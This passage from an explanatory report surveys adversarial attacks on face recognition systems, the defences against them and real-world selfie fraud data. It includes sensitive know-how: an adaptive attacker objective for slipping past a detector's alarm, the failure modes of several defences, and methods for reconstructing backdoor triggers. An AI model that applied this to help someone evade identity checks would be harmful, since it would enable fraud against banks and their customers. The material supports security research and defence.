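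*Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) introduces FaceCloak, which needs only one photograph of the user. On average across six models, one version prevented a correct top match 85.8% of the time and kept the correct name out of the top five 79.5% of the time. The second figure is more relevant to police searches, where an investigator looks through a list of candidates. How well FaceCloak works after common image processing depends on the model and the type of processing.

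In *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) surveyed this field and other protective uses of adversarial changes. They found that researchers still test most protections against opponents who adapt little or not at all, and that there is little evidence from outside controlled benchmarks. They remain optimistic about the general approach because models are still sensitive to faint patterns after a decade of new architectures. But this sensitivity helps only with photographs that people have not yet posted. CLIP was also sensitive to such patterns, and a new cloak could have fooled it, yet pictures that already carried LowKey's pattern were no longer protected.

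A fair way to test whether protection lasts would be to keep a set of altered photographs and run each new recogniser on them when it comes out. *Protego* did nearly the opposite, since the unseen models it reports protecting against include FaceNet and MagFace, which were about ten and four years old at the time.

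## Which defences hold, and against which attacker?

To resist these attacks, an operator can change how the model learns, clean or screen the pictures it receives, or build it so that small changes to a picture provably can't alter its decisions. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) groups defences similarly and concludes that no single mechanism covers every attack. Test results also depend heavily on whether the attacker knew about the defence.

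### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training shows the model attacked pictures with the correct names, so that it learns to ignore the changes. Yang and colleagues write the problem as:

min over w: average over i of [ max over ‖ηᵢ‖∞ ≤ ε: L(f(xᵢ + ηᵢ; w), yᵢ) ]

The inner part simulates the attacker. For each photograph xᵢ, it searches for the change ηᵢ that most increases the model's error L, measured against the correct name yᵢ. The outer part is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights w to reduce the error on the changed photographs. Training alternates between the two. With nine attack steps per photograph, as in this study, it takes roughly ten times as many gradient calculations as ordinary training.

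Yang and colleagues trained on images altered by up to 8 brightness levels. They then used the basic iterative method, with full knowledge of the weights, to measure the smallest change per colour value that fooled each model. The table gives the medians in brightness levels.

| Defence | Accuracy on unaltered pairs | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (15 models) | 98.2% to 99.7% | 1.1 to 1.8 | 0.8 to 1.4 |
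| JPEG compression | 99.6% | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Fewer brightness levels | 99.6% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Adversarial training | 91.3% | 10.3 | 10.2 |

Adversarial training was by far the strongest defence, but it cut accuracy on ordinary comparisons from over 98% to about 91%. Accuracy fell further, to between 85.0% and 88.9%, in versions that used the loss functions of ArcFace and similar methods.

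*StyleAT*, the source of the BoundStyle attack described earlier, avoids this loss by retraining a finished model instead of training one from scratch. The training data combines unaltered faces, faces edited with a quick three-step version of BoundStyle, and edited faces with added pixel noise. The next table shows the share of genuine pairs that a ResNet model accepted at a false match rate of 1%. The attackers knew both the model and the defence.

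| Attack | LFW: before | LFW: after | VGG-Face: before | VGG-Face: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1% | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| BoundStyle, medium | 70.8% | 84.3% | 59.6% | 65.4% |
| BoundStyle, strongest | 39.5% | 50.7% | 34.6% | 35.3% |
| DiffPrivate, strongest | 33.8% | 47.2% | 17.4% | 18.1% |

The defence helped on LFW, even against DiffPrivate, which it had not been trained on. Against the strongest attacks on VGG-Face, it protected about one pair out of 156. The tests used only digital dodging attacks, so the results don't cover impersonation.

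The same study shows that a defence can look much stronger when the attacker doesn't know about it. Without the defence, a second model, RepVGG, accepted 38.0% of LFW pairs under the strongest DiffPrivate attack. With the defence, it accepted 88.9% if the attacker had prepared the pictures on the undefended model, but only 50.0% if the attacker had used the defended one. Preparing the pictures on the defended model therefore removed about three quarters of the apparent gain.

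### Training on glasses and patches

Training a model to resist faint noise may not protect it against patterned glasses. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested this in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, using a closed-set classifier of ten people. They added Sharif and colleagues' eyeglass frames to digital photographs, and assumed an attacker with full knowledge of the model. Under a strong attack, the best noise-trained classifier identified fewer than 40% of the faces correctly. The training had also lowered its accuracy on unaltered faces by about 20 percentage points, to below 70%. The noise-trained classifiers did much better against the faint noise they had trained on, so they failed mainly because the glasses were a different kind of attack.

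Wu and colleagues therefore changed the inner part of the formula so that the simulated attacker places a rectangle of fixed size anywhere on the picture and fills it with any colours. According to *FACESEC*, this training improved robustness to spectacle frames by 80% but usually failed against face masks. The training can make other attacks easier. In *StyleAT*'s tests, it lowered ResNet's acceptance rate under the strongest BoundStyle attack on LFW from 39.5% to 35.4%.

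*Robust Face Verification via Disentangled Representations* (2020) measures a verifier by the chance that a random pair of images of the same person scores higher than a random pair of different people, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Adversarial training raised this from 0.590 to 0.868 under an attack with glasses and from 0.657 to 0.893 under one with a patch over the eyes, and it hardly changed the figure for unaltered faces (0.977 and 0.978). However, the measure averages over all thresholds, so it can hide a high error rate at a strict one.

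### Detecting and cleaning altered pictures

An operator can defend a model without changing it by adding a network that flags altered pictures, or a step that cleans them. Kilany and Mahfouz explain that some systems clean only flagged pictures because cleaning also damages genuine faces. Suppose that, among genuine faces, cleaning causes 3% to be rejected and the network wrongly flags 2%. Cleaning every picture would turn away 3 genuine users in 100, while cleaning only flagged pictures would turn away about 6 in 10,000.

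Simple filters are a weak defence. JPEG compression looked useful in the first table, but it made no clear difference against the Carlini–Wagner attack, where dodging typically required a change of 0.75 levels with compression and 0.54 to 0.85 levels without it.

DiffPure, a stronger cleaner, adds noise to the picture, then uses a diffusion model to rebuild a natural-looking face. In *StyleAT*'s tests against attackers who didn't know about the cleaner, DiffPure raised acceptance by up to 36.6 percentage points under DiffPrivate but lowered it by up to 6 points under BoundStyle. This is probably because BoundStyle's output, such as a slightly older face, already looks natural and leaves nothing to remove. *Flux-Guard* (2026) also reports that its tool, which alters photographs to hide a person's identity, has high success after DiffPure, JPEG compression and two kinds of smoothing.

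### When the attacker plans for the defence

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. Suppose that a system flags pictures whose alarm score d reaches 0.50, and that it accepts a match at a similarity of 0.40. A dodger can add the alarm to the quantity they minimise:

s(x′) + λ · max(0, d(x′) − 0.50)

The second term is zero while the picture stays below the alarm, and λ sets how much the attacker cares about staying there. With λ = 1, four invented pictures compare as follows:

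| Picture | Similarity s | Alarm d | Value to minimise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.80 | Recognised |
| A | −0.10 | 0.97 | 0.37 | Flagged |
| B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | Dodges unnoticed |
| C | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.55 | Recognised |

An attacker who doesn't know about the alarm minimises s alone, chooses A and gets caught. If a test included only such attackers, the detector would appear to stop the attack, but an attacker who knows about the alarm would choose B. The detector still helps because B is only 0.10 below the threshold, compared with 0.50 for A, and an attack with a smaller margin is more likely to fail on an unseen model or after resizing. The operator can also keep the alarm score secret, as with similarity scores, though an attacker may be able to train a surrogate detector.

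Defensive distillation relied on obfuscated gradients. According to Chattopadhyay and colleagues, it cut an attack's success on one image classifier from 95% to under 0.5% by shrinking the gradients by a factor of about 10³⁰. Adversarial images still existed, and Carlini and Wagner found them in 2017 by using a different objective. Random steps such as resizing also offer limited protection, because an attacker can average over them with expectation over transformation.

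### Guarantees and their size

A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the decision, whatever the attacker knows. Adversarial training offers no such proof (*Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026), and exhaustively checking an ordinary network that is large enough to be useful takes far too long.

Randomised smoothing gets around this by adding random noise to many copies of a picture and taking a majority vote. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) explains the guarantee. For a yes-or-no decision, it covers every change whose total length ‖x′ − x‖₂ is below:

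r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p is a cautious estimate of the majority's share of the votes, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If p is below one half, the system gives no answer. Because p comes from a sample of noisy copies, the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

For a face, the guarantee covers only tiny changes. If σ is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 and 99% of the noisy copies agree, it covers changes up to a length r of 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. Spread evenly over the 37,632 colour values of an aligned face, a change of that length alters each value by about three quarters of one brightness level. An attack that changes every value by 8 levels has a length of 6.1. Covering it would take noise with a σ of about 2.6, which would obscure the picture.

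Attacks with glasses are even further outside the guarantee. Frames that change 6.5% of an image's pixel values by half their full range make a change with an L2 length of about 25. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, a smoothed classifier correctly identified fewer than 20% of faces under fairly weak glasses attacks, and almost none under strong ones.

*LipSim* (2023), which compares general images rather than faces, uses a network whose embedding never moves further than its input. If embeddings have length 1, an input change of length 0.20 can shift a similarity score by at most 0.20. A pair that scores 0.60 is therefore guaranteed, without a vote, to stay above a threshold of 0.40 under any input change shorter than 0.20.

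*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) instead guarantees a minimum similarity between the embeddings of the altered and original pictures:

similarity ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

S measures, from 0 to 1, how well the embedding survives noise, and ε is the length of the change. With S = 0.95 and ε equal to σ, the guaranteed minimum similarity between the original and altered pictures' embeddings is 0.48, which allows the embedding to turn by 61 degrees. A verifier compares the altered picture with somebody's reference picture, so an impersonator whose embedding starts at a right angle to the victim's could end up 29 degrees away, at a similarity of 0.88. The guaranteed minimum would have to be much higher to protect a face verifier.

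An attacker can also generate a new face instead of slightly changing an existing photograph. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* did this and exposed weaknesses in adversarially trained face models and in a certified one. The certified model's proof is still correct, but it covers only changes of limited size to an existing image, so it doesn't apply to a new face.

### Removing patches before detection

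*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of patch defences, but it covers detectors that look for people, not faces. It tests 11 defences on 11 detectors, using 94 types of patch and 94,000 images. Most of the defences locate the patch and then cover or repair that area. The table shows average precision, averaged over the detectors, for patches meant to hide people. The attackers who made these patches knew the detector but not the defence. The last column describes separate tests with adaptive attackers.

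| Defence | What it looks for | Average precision | Against adaptive attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7% | – |
| NutNet | Areas unlike ordinary images | 76.5% | Weakened |
| PAD | Areas that don't belong in the scene | 76.1% | Mostly held |
| NAPGuard | Patches like those in its training data | 75.9% | Weakened |
| LGS | Sharp changes in texture | 71.6% | Smoother patches got past it |
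| SAC | Patches like those in its training data | 60.9% | Easily bypassed |
| Jedi | Unusually dense detail | 58.9% | Fairly robust |

Jedi held up because removing dense detail from a patch also weakens the attack. PAD's resistance is harder to interpret. Zheng and colleagues attribute it partly to a complex segmentation model that makes gradients hard to use, and the same difficulty made defensive distillation look strong. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a live camera, and in tests with printed patches it often misidentified people as patches.

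Two certified defences did worse in practice, reaching 68.5% and 69.2% with one patch per picture and the detector YOLOv3, compared with 87.4% for NutNet. Their guarantees also depend on assumptions about the number and size of the patches. These figures do not apply directly to faces, because a patch on a shirt leaves the head and legs visible, while one on a face may cover the features that a face detector needs. Even with the patch removed, the detector may still miss the face.

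### Searching a model for a backdoor

A company that can't use early identity pruning can still look for a trigger in the finished network. Trigger reconstruction asks, for each name t, how small a pattern is enough to make everyone look like t. Raj, Pal and Arora (2025), in *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, solve:

min over v: average over x of [ L(f(x + v), t) + λ₁ · TV(v) + λ₂ · ‖v‖₁ ]

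The first term is low when the network gives the name t to faces with the pattern v. The total variation, TV, keeps the pattern smooth, and ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of all the changes, keeps it small. The search needs the network's weights and clean photographs, 200 in this case.

The result is usually a coloured smudge that nobody could wear. Raj and colleagues therefore compare it with pictures of 50 real accessories, such as hats, sunglasses and false moustaches, and find where each fits the smudge best. They then paste each accessory onto clean faces at that spot and count how often the network outputs t.

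They tested this on 50 closed-set networks, each with a different accessory as its trigger. In 74% of cases, the top five candidates included an accessory of the right type and colour, compared with 56% for trying every accessory in many positions. When the trigger combined two objects, the method identified it in only 20% of cases, though the objects it proposed still worked 89% of the time on average.

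Deciding whether a network has a backdoor proved harder. In a test with ten clean and ten backdoored networks, the method flagged over 90% of the backdoored ones but also half of the clean ones. At those rates, if one downloaded model in 100 had a backdoor, only about one in 50 flagged models would have one. Raj and colleagues interpret the false alarms as accidental backdoors. An operator would want to know about those too, since something like a red hat could make the network mistake strangers for a particular person even if nobody planned it.

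The method also needs a list of names, which a feature extractor doesn't have. Searching instead for a pattern that makes different people match each other would probably raise many false alarms, because FIBA's patches have this effect even on clean extractors.

### Removing a backdoor or comparing two models

Fine-pruning tries to remove a backdoor without identifying its trigger. The defender runs clean faces through the network, deletes the units that hardly respond, and retrains the rest on clean faces. This also requires access to the weights. It works best if the backdoor sits in units that ordinary faces don't use. An attacker can avoid relying on such units. For example, Zehavi and colleagues' edit to the last layer adds none.

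Model pairing, the approach mentioned earlier for open-set systems, needs a second extractor but not the suspect model's weights. The defender uses ordinary faces to fit a matrix A that translates embeddings from the first model, f₁, into the space of the second, f₂. For each new picture, the system then computes:

agreement(x) = similarity(A · f₁(x), f₂(x))

If sunglasses make the first model mistake a stranger for Anna but don't fool the second, the two embeddings disagree and the system can reject the picture. The second model doesn't have to be clean, as long as it doesn't respond to the same trigger in the same way. Two copies of one tampered model would agree, so the check would miss the attack. Blurred or badly lit faces may also cause disagreement when there is no attack.

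### Asking vision-language models about triggers

A defender can also screen the pictures themselves, in the training data and at login. Zelenkova, Swallow and colleagues (2022), in *Resurrecting Trust in Facial Recognition*, trained a classifier to recognise poisoned pictures and added noise only to those. This reduced the attack's success rate to at most 20% and lowered accuracy by at most 2.4%.

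Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Correction*, replaced the classifier with five commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They asked each model whether a picture contained a suspicious patch, accessory or makeup, and flagged the picture if at least three of the five answers were yes. The vote caught all 27 poisoned pictures in two sets of 100 faces. It wrongly flagged 5 of 90 clean pictures in one set and 1 of 83 in the other. GPT-4.1 alone made no mistakes on either set, so it did slightly better than the vote.

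A defence that misses 10% of poisoned pictures would still catch all 27 in this test about 6% of the time. The triggers were added digitally and came from two attacks published before the defence. Real sunglasses on a real face might not look suspicious. An operator using the defence would also have to send customers' faces to several outside companies.

The second half of the method, which "corrects" flagged pictures, is much less convincing. It changes each picture until a classifier gives the right name, and Wahida and colleagues report that this always worked. They also say that the method needs no trusted training data, but the correction uses a classifier trained only on clean data, as well as the picture's true name. The system doesn't have the true name at a login. If it used the claimed name instead, the correction would push an impostor's picture towards the victim, which is an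 impersonation attack.

The corrections are also large. The most altered colour value in each picture changed by 57 levels on average in one set and 85 in the other. Someone who can change a picture that much and has the classifier's weights can usually make it output any name they want, so the perfect success rate doesn't show that the trigger is gone.

### Defences and attackers compared

"Untested" in this table means that none of the results above covers the combination. An aware attacker is one who knew about the defence.

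| Defence | Helped against | Failed against | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on faint noise | Faint noise, aware attacker | Glasses | Projected light |
| Training on rectangles | Glasses | Face masks, strongest BoundStyle edits | Projected light |
| *StyleAT* | Generated edits, partly, aware attacker | Strongest edits on VGG-Face | Impersonation, attacks at a camera |
| JPEG compression | Basic iterative noise, slightly | Carlini–Wagner noise | Glasses |
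| DiffPure | DiffPrivate, unaware attacker | BoundStyle | Aware attacker |
| Randomised smoothing | Very small changes, with proof | Glasses | Generated edits |
| Patch removal | Patches that hide people, unaware attacker | Aware attacker, for several methods | Patches that hide faces |
| Trigger reconstruction | Single accessories in closed-set networks | Telling clean networks from backdoored ones | Feature extractors |
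| Vision-language vote | Digital patches and makeup | – | Real accessories at a camera |

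## Do attacks seen in practice resemble the ones studied?

Fraudsters attack face verification mostly with simpler methods than the ones researchers study. They hold up a photograph, play a video of a real person, or blend their own face with a victim's. No case or dataset described below includes a confirmed use of a planted backdoor or a pattern optimised against a feature extractor.

### In front of the camera or behind it

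Companies that fight this fraud sort attacks by how the false picture reaches the system. In a presentation attack, the attacker puts something in front of the camera, such as a printed photograph, a screen or a mask. In an injection attack, the attacker sends the recognition software another video stream in place of the camera's.

Injection matters for the research on digital evasion because it bypasses the camera. If x′ is the attacker's altered picture and C stands for everything that printing, lighting and the lens do to it, the system receives:

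- in a presentation attack: C(x′)
- in an injection attack: x′

Sharif and colleagues showed that printing and scanning alone would destroy a faint pattern, but an injected image bypasses the camera and doesn't need to be printed. Attackers can therefore control individual pixels, as digital attacks assume, even when a service requires a live selfie, just as they can when it accepts uploaded files.

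That control still has limits. The software crops and resizes an injected face just as it does an uploaded one, and if the service asks for a video with random head movements, the pattern has to work in many different frames.

Injection also gives a spoof check less to detect, because an injected recording of a living person shows a real face with no paper edges or screen texture. Persona (2026), a company that sells selfie checks, recommends that services look for signs that the video didn't come from the device's camera. Such a check doesn't depend on what the video shows, so it would stop an injected adversarial pattern as readily as an injected deepfake.

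The word "deepfake" blurs these distinctions because it describes the content of a picture, not its route into the system. In September 2026, Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo launched a Digital Taxonomy of Fraud, which *Beyond 'deepfake'* (Singal, 2026) describes as an attempt to give the industry a common language for selfie fraud. Persona has a commercial interest in how its customers understand the problem, but recording content and route separately is still useful, and Persona does so in its own fraud statistics.

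### 27 million failed selfies

Persona analysed just over 27 million selfies from early 2026 that had failed its checks for fraud-related reasons. It excluded failures caused by bad light or a covered face.

| Route | No AI-generated content | AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 17.9 million (66.2%) | 5.4 million (20.0%) |
| Injection | 2.8 million (10.3%) | 0.95 million (3.5%) |

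About 86% of the attempts were presentation attacks. AI-generated content was about as common in presentation attacks (23%) as in injection attacks (25%), so attackers who bypassed the camera still mostly used recordings of real people. Persona suggests they may be trying to avoid checks designed to catch AI-generated faces.

Many of the people in those recordings had been tricked into sending a selfie, or had accepted money without fully understanding what it was for. Persona says that fraud marketplaces have sold packages of personal details, documents and video selfies for $12. If the documents and the video in a package belong to the same person, the feature extractor is correct to match them, so a lower false match rate or an adversarially trained model would not prevent this kind of fraud.

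Persona's figures count every attempt, including retries, and some groups use bots to make hundreds of thousands of attempts, so a few crude operations could account for much of the total. Persona also treats each of these failures as fraud, although its customers set their own thresholds and a strict one will reject some honest people. The most serious limitation is that the data omit every attack that worked, whatever method it used.

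### Two bank frauds

The best-documented case comes from Amsterdam. The Dutch bank ABN AMRO let people open an account by submitting a photograph of an identity document and a selfie. According to Dutch News' *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026), prosecutors told the court in March 2026 that a man had opened 46 accounts in other people's names with doctored pictures of his own face. He had collected some victims' identity documents from social media, and other victims had sent theirs in reply to an advertisement for a flat.

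The man denied knowing about the deepfakes and said someone else had made them after taking over his computer remotely. In June the court sentenced him to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended. The court put the number of accounts at 47, according to a summary by the news aggregator Drimble, *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026). According to Drimble's *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026), he also has to pay the bank just over €13,000, about twice what prosecutors had requested.

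*Deepfake Bank Fraud*, an analysis by Brightside, a company that sells security training, says he used face-swapping software to merge his features with the photograph on each document. This resembles face morphing, except that the blend was in the new picture instead of the stored reference. The victim's own photograph would have matched at least as well, so he probably blended the faces to make the result look like a fresh selfie instead of a copy of the document.

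The scheme failed when one application combined a woman's document with a selfie of a man. Brightside says the blend fooled the software but not a person who looked at it. Kim and colleagues' reconstructed faces have the same weakness.

It isn't publicly known whether the man uploaded his pictures or injected them, so even this case can't be confidently assigned to one route. The reports also don't include the number of applications the bank rejected, so the attack's success rate can't be calculated.

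A Hong Kong case comes closer to providing one. Brightside reports that police arrested eight people there in April 2025 over 44 bank account applications made with 21 stolen identity cards. About 30 of the applications succeeded. The group had blended the fraudsters' faces with the cardholders' photographs. A good spoof or injection check might have caught the blend if it was in the selfie. But if it was in the copy of the identity card, a fraudster could have shown their own face to a real camera, and only a check of the document would have helped.

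Both cases are recent. In a May 2024 written answer in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid De Vree (PVV) aan de Minister van Financiën* (2024), the Dutch finance minister said that a face recognition fraud then in the news had not happened in Europe or at a Dutch bank. The ABN AMRO accounts date from 2025.

### How the two kinds of attacker compare

The table sets the attackers in the research literature against the two bank frauds and Persona's data.

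| Attacker in the research | Closest match in these cases and data |
|---|---|
| Optimises the pixels of a digital picture | Face swaps and injected videos, with no confirmed optimised pattern |
| Wears patterned glasses, makeup or projected light | Ordinary photographs, screens and masks |
| Reconstructs a face from scores, or uses a master face | None |
| Puts a morph in the stored reference | Blended selfies, and possibly blended document photographs |
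| Dodges a match or hides from the detector | None |
| Plants a backdoor | None |

Much of the difference comes from the setting. Researchers usually assume that the system already holds a reference that the attacker can't change and may never have seen. Someone who opens an account in another person's name supplies both the selfie and the picture of the document. A fraudster with the victim's photograph doesn't need 100 carefully chosen queries or a face that matches many strangers.

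Among the physical attacks, AdvColor's lit photographs and Ghost Attack's reflections most resemble the attacks seen in practice, because both start with a picture of the victim. Fraudsters appear to hold up the picture without optimising the attack.

### What official tests cover

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), a series of tests of products that verify identity remotely. The 2025 round had three phases: matching selfies to documents, authenticating the documents, and detecting presentation attacks (Biometric Update, *Remote Identity Validation Rally enters biometric PAD phase*). The third phase covered high-resolution photographs, displays and face masks (Intelligence Community News, *DHS announces phase 3 of RIVR*).

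Face matching systems did better than document checking systems. Five systems met the department's goals for matching, according to Incode (2026), a vendor that says it was one of them. Of seven document systems, one met the target for wrongly accepted documents and another met the target for wrongly rejected documents, but none met both. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* concludes that none was robust. Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026), from another vendor, reports that nearly half the systems did no better than chance. A fraudster who can get a forged document accepted can put their own photograph on it, so they do not need to fool the face comparison.

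*DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (Kimery, 2026) reports that DHS extended the tests to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents in September 2026. The summary on Newsroom America lists document validation, selfie matching, attack detection and the sharing of deepfake data, with applications opening in stages. The list fits the documented frauds well but doesn't include optimised patterns or backdoors. The document tests use genuine and counterfeit documents photographed with smartphones, and *Inside DHS’s RIVR* (Singal, 2026) notes that the error rates are measured independently. Independent measurement is valuable because most published figures in this field come from companies that sell defences.

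NIST's evaluation of deepfake detectors is closer to the research literature because it includes adversarial attacks. NIST warns that the performance of current detectors drops by 45% to 50% between academic tests and real use. But a deepfake detector checks whether a picture is artificial, so its results are little help in predicting whether an altered picture would match somebody else.

Attacks at the camera and injected data are covered by separate standards. NIST's 2025 identity guidelines also make detecting injection attacks an objective at higher levels of assurance, as Brightside notes. Independent laboratories now test whether products can do this. Burt (2026), in *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, reports that a product from the face recognition company Idemia PS blocked every injection attack that the laboratory BixeLab tried.

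How much a perfect score proves depends on the number of attempts. If the true success rate is p, the chance that n independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

p ≈ 3/n

A product that blocks 100 attempts out of 100 could still let through 3% of such attacks, and one that blocks 1,000 out of 1,000 could let through 0.3%. At 0.3%, a group that made 100,000 attempts would succeed about 300 times if nothing else stopped it. The calculation also covers only the kinds of attack that the laboratory chose, and a fraudster who studies one product can look for others.

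Academic work has a similar gap. *Exploring the Security of Mobile Face Recognition* (2025), a survey of attacks on phones, argues that current datasets and tests are limited by their controlled laboratory conditions, and calls for standard evaluations in everyday settings.

### Unnecessary or unnoticed?

Coco Tang, a product architect at Persona, says that the most sophisticated attackers who inject AI-generated selfies often suppress visible flaws or add noise to avoid detection. This noise is the closest thing to an adversarial pattern in this evidence, but it seems to target the checks for artificial faces rather than the feature extractor. Persona gives no count of such cases and doesn't say that anyone computed the noise from a model. Random noise could hide traces of a generator, but it has almost no effect on a similarity score.

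One explanation for the absence is that fraudsters don't need optimised attacks. Pictures that blended two faces worked dozens of times at ABN AMRO and in about 30 of 44 applications in Hong Kong. An optimised pattern takes more skill, and it can fail on a model or crop it wasn't designed for. A faint pattern also leaves the fraudster's own face in the bank's records, next to a document that shows somebody else, whereas a face swap looks something like the victim.

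The other explanation is that optimised attacks succeed and nobody recognises them. Persona's data can't rule this out, because they leave out every success. In an invented example, fraudsters make a million simple attempts, of which a service catches 99%, and 1,000 optimised ones, of which it catches 10%. The optimised attacks would make up only 0.01% of the failures (100 of 990,100) but about 8% of the successes (900 of 10,900).

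Successful fraud eventually leaves traces when somebody loses money. Fraudsters used the ABN AMRO accounts for scams in which callers pose as bank staff, and the victims of such scams complain. An investigator who then found a stranger's face beside the account holder's document would know that the check had failed, but might attribute it to an ordinary false match because nothing visible would point to an optimised pattern.

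The first explanation is the more convincing one for impersonation at account opening, because the cheap methods demonstrably work. It is much weaker for dodging and hiding. Someone who avoids a watchlist match triggers no alert and leaves no victim to complain, so one would expect no reports whether or not it happens. The same is true of a backdoor that lets a stranger in under an insider's name, because the system records an ordinary login.

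Banks could reduce the uncertainty by re-examining the selfies from confirmed frauds. A face swap should match the victim on almost any good face recognition model, while a pattern tuned to one model usually loses much of its effect on an unrelated model or after slight blurring. A selfie that matched only on the bank's own model would be worth investigating, although this check would miss the patterns that transfer best, since they would match on other models too.
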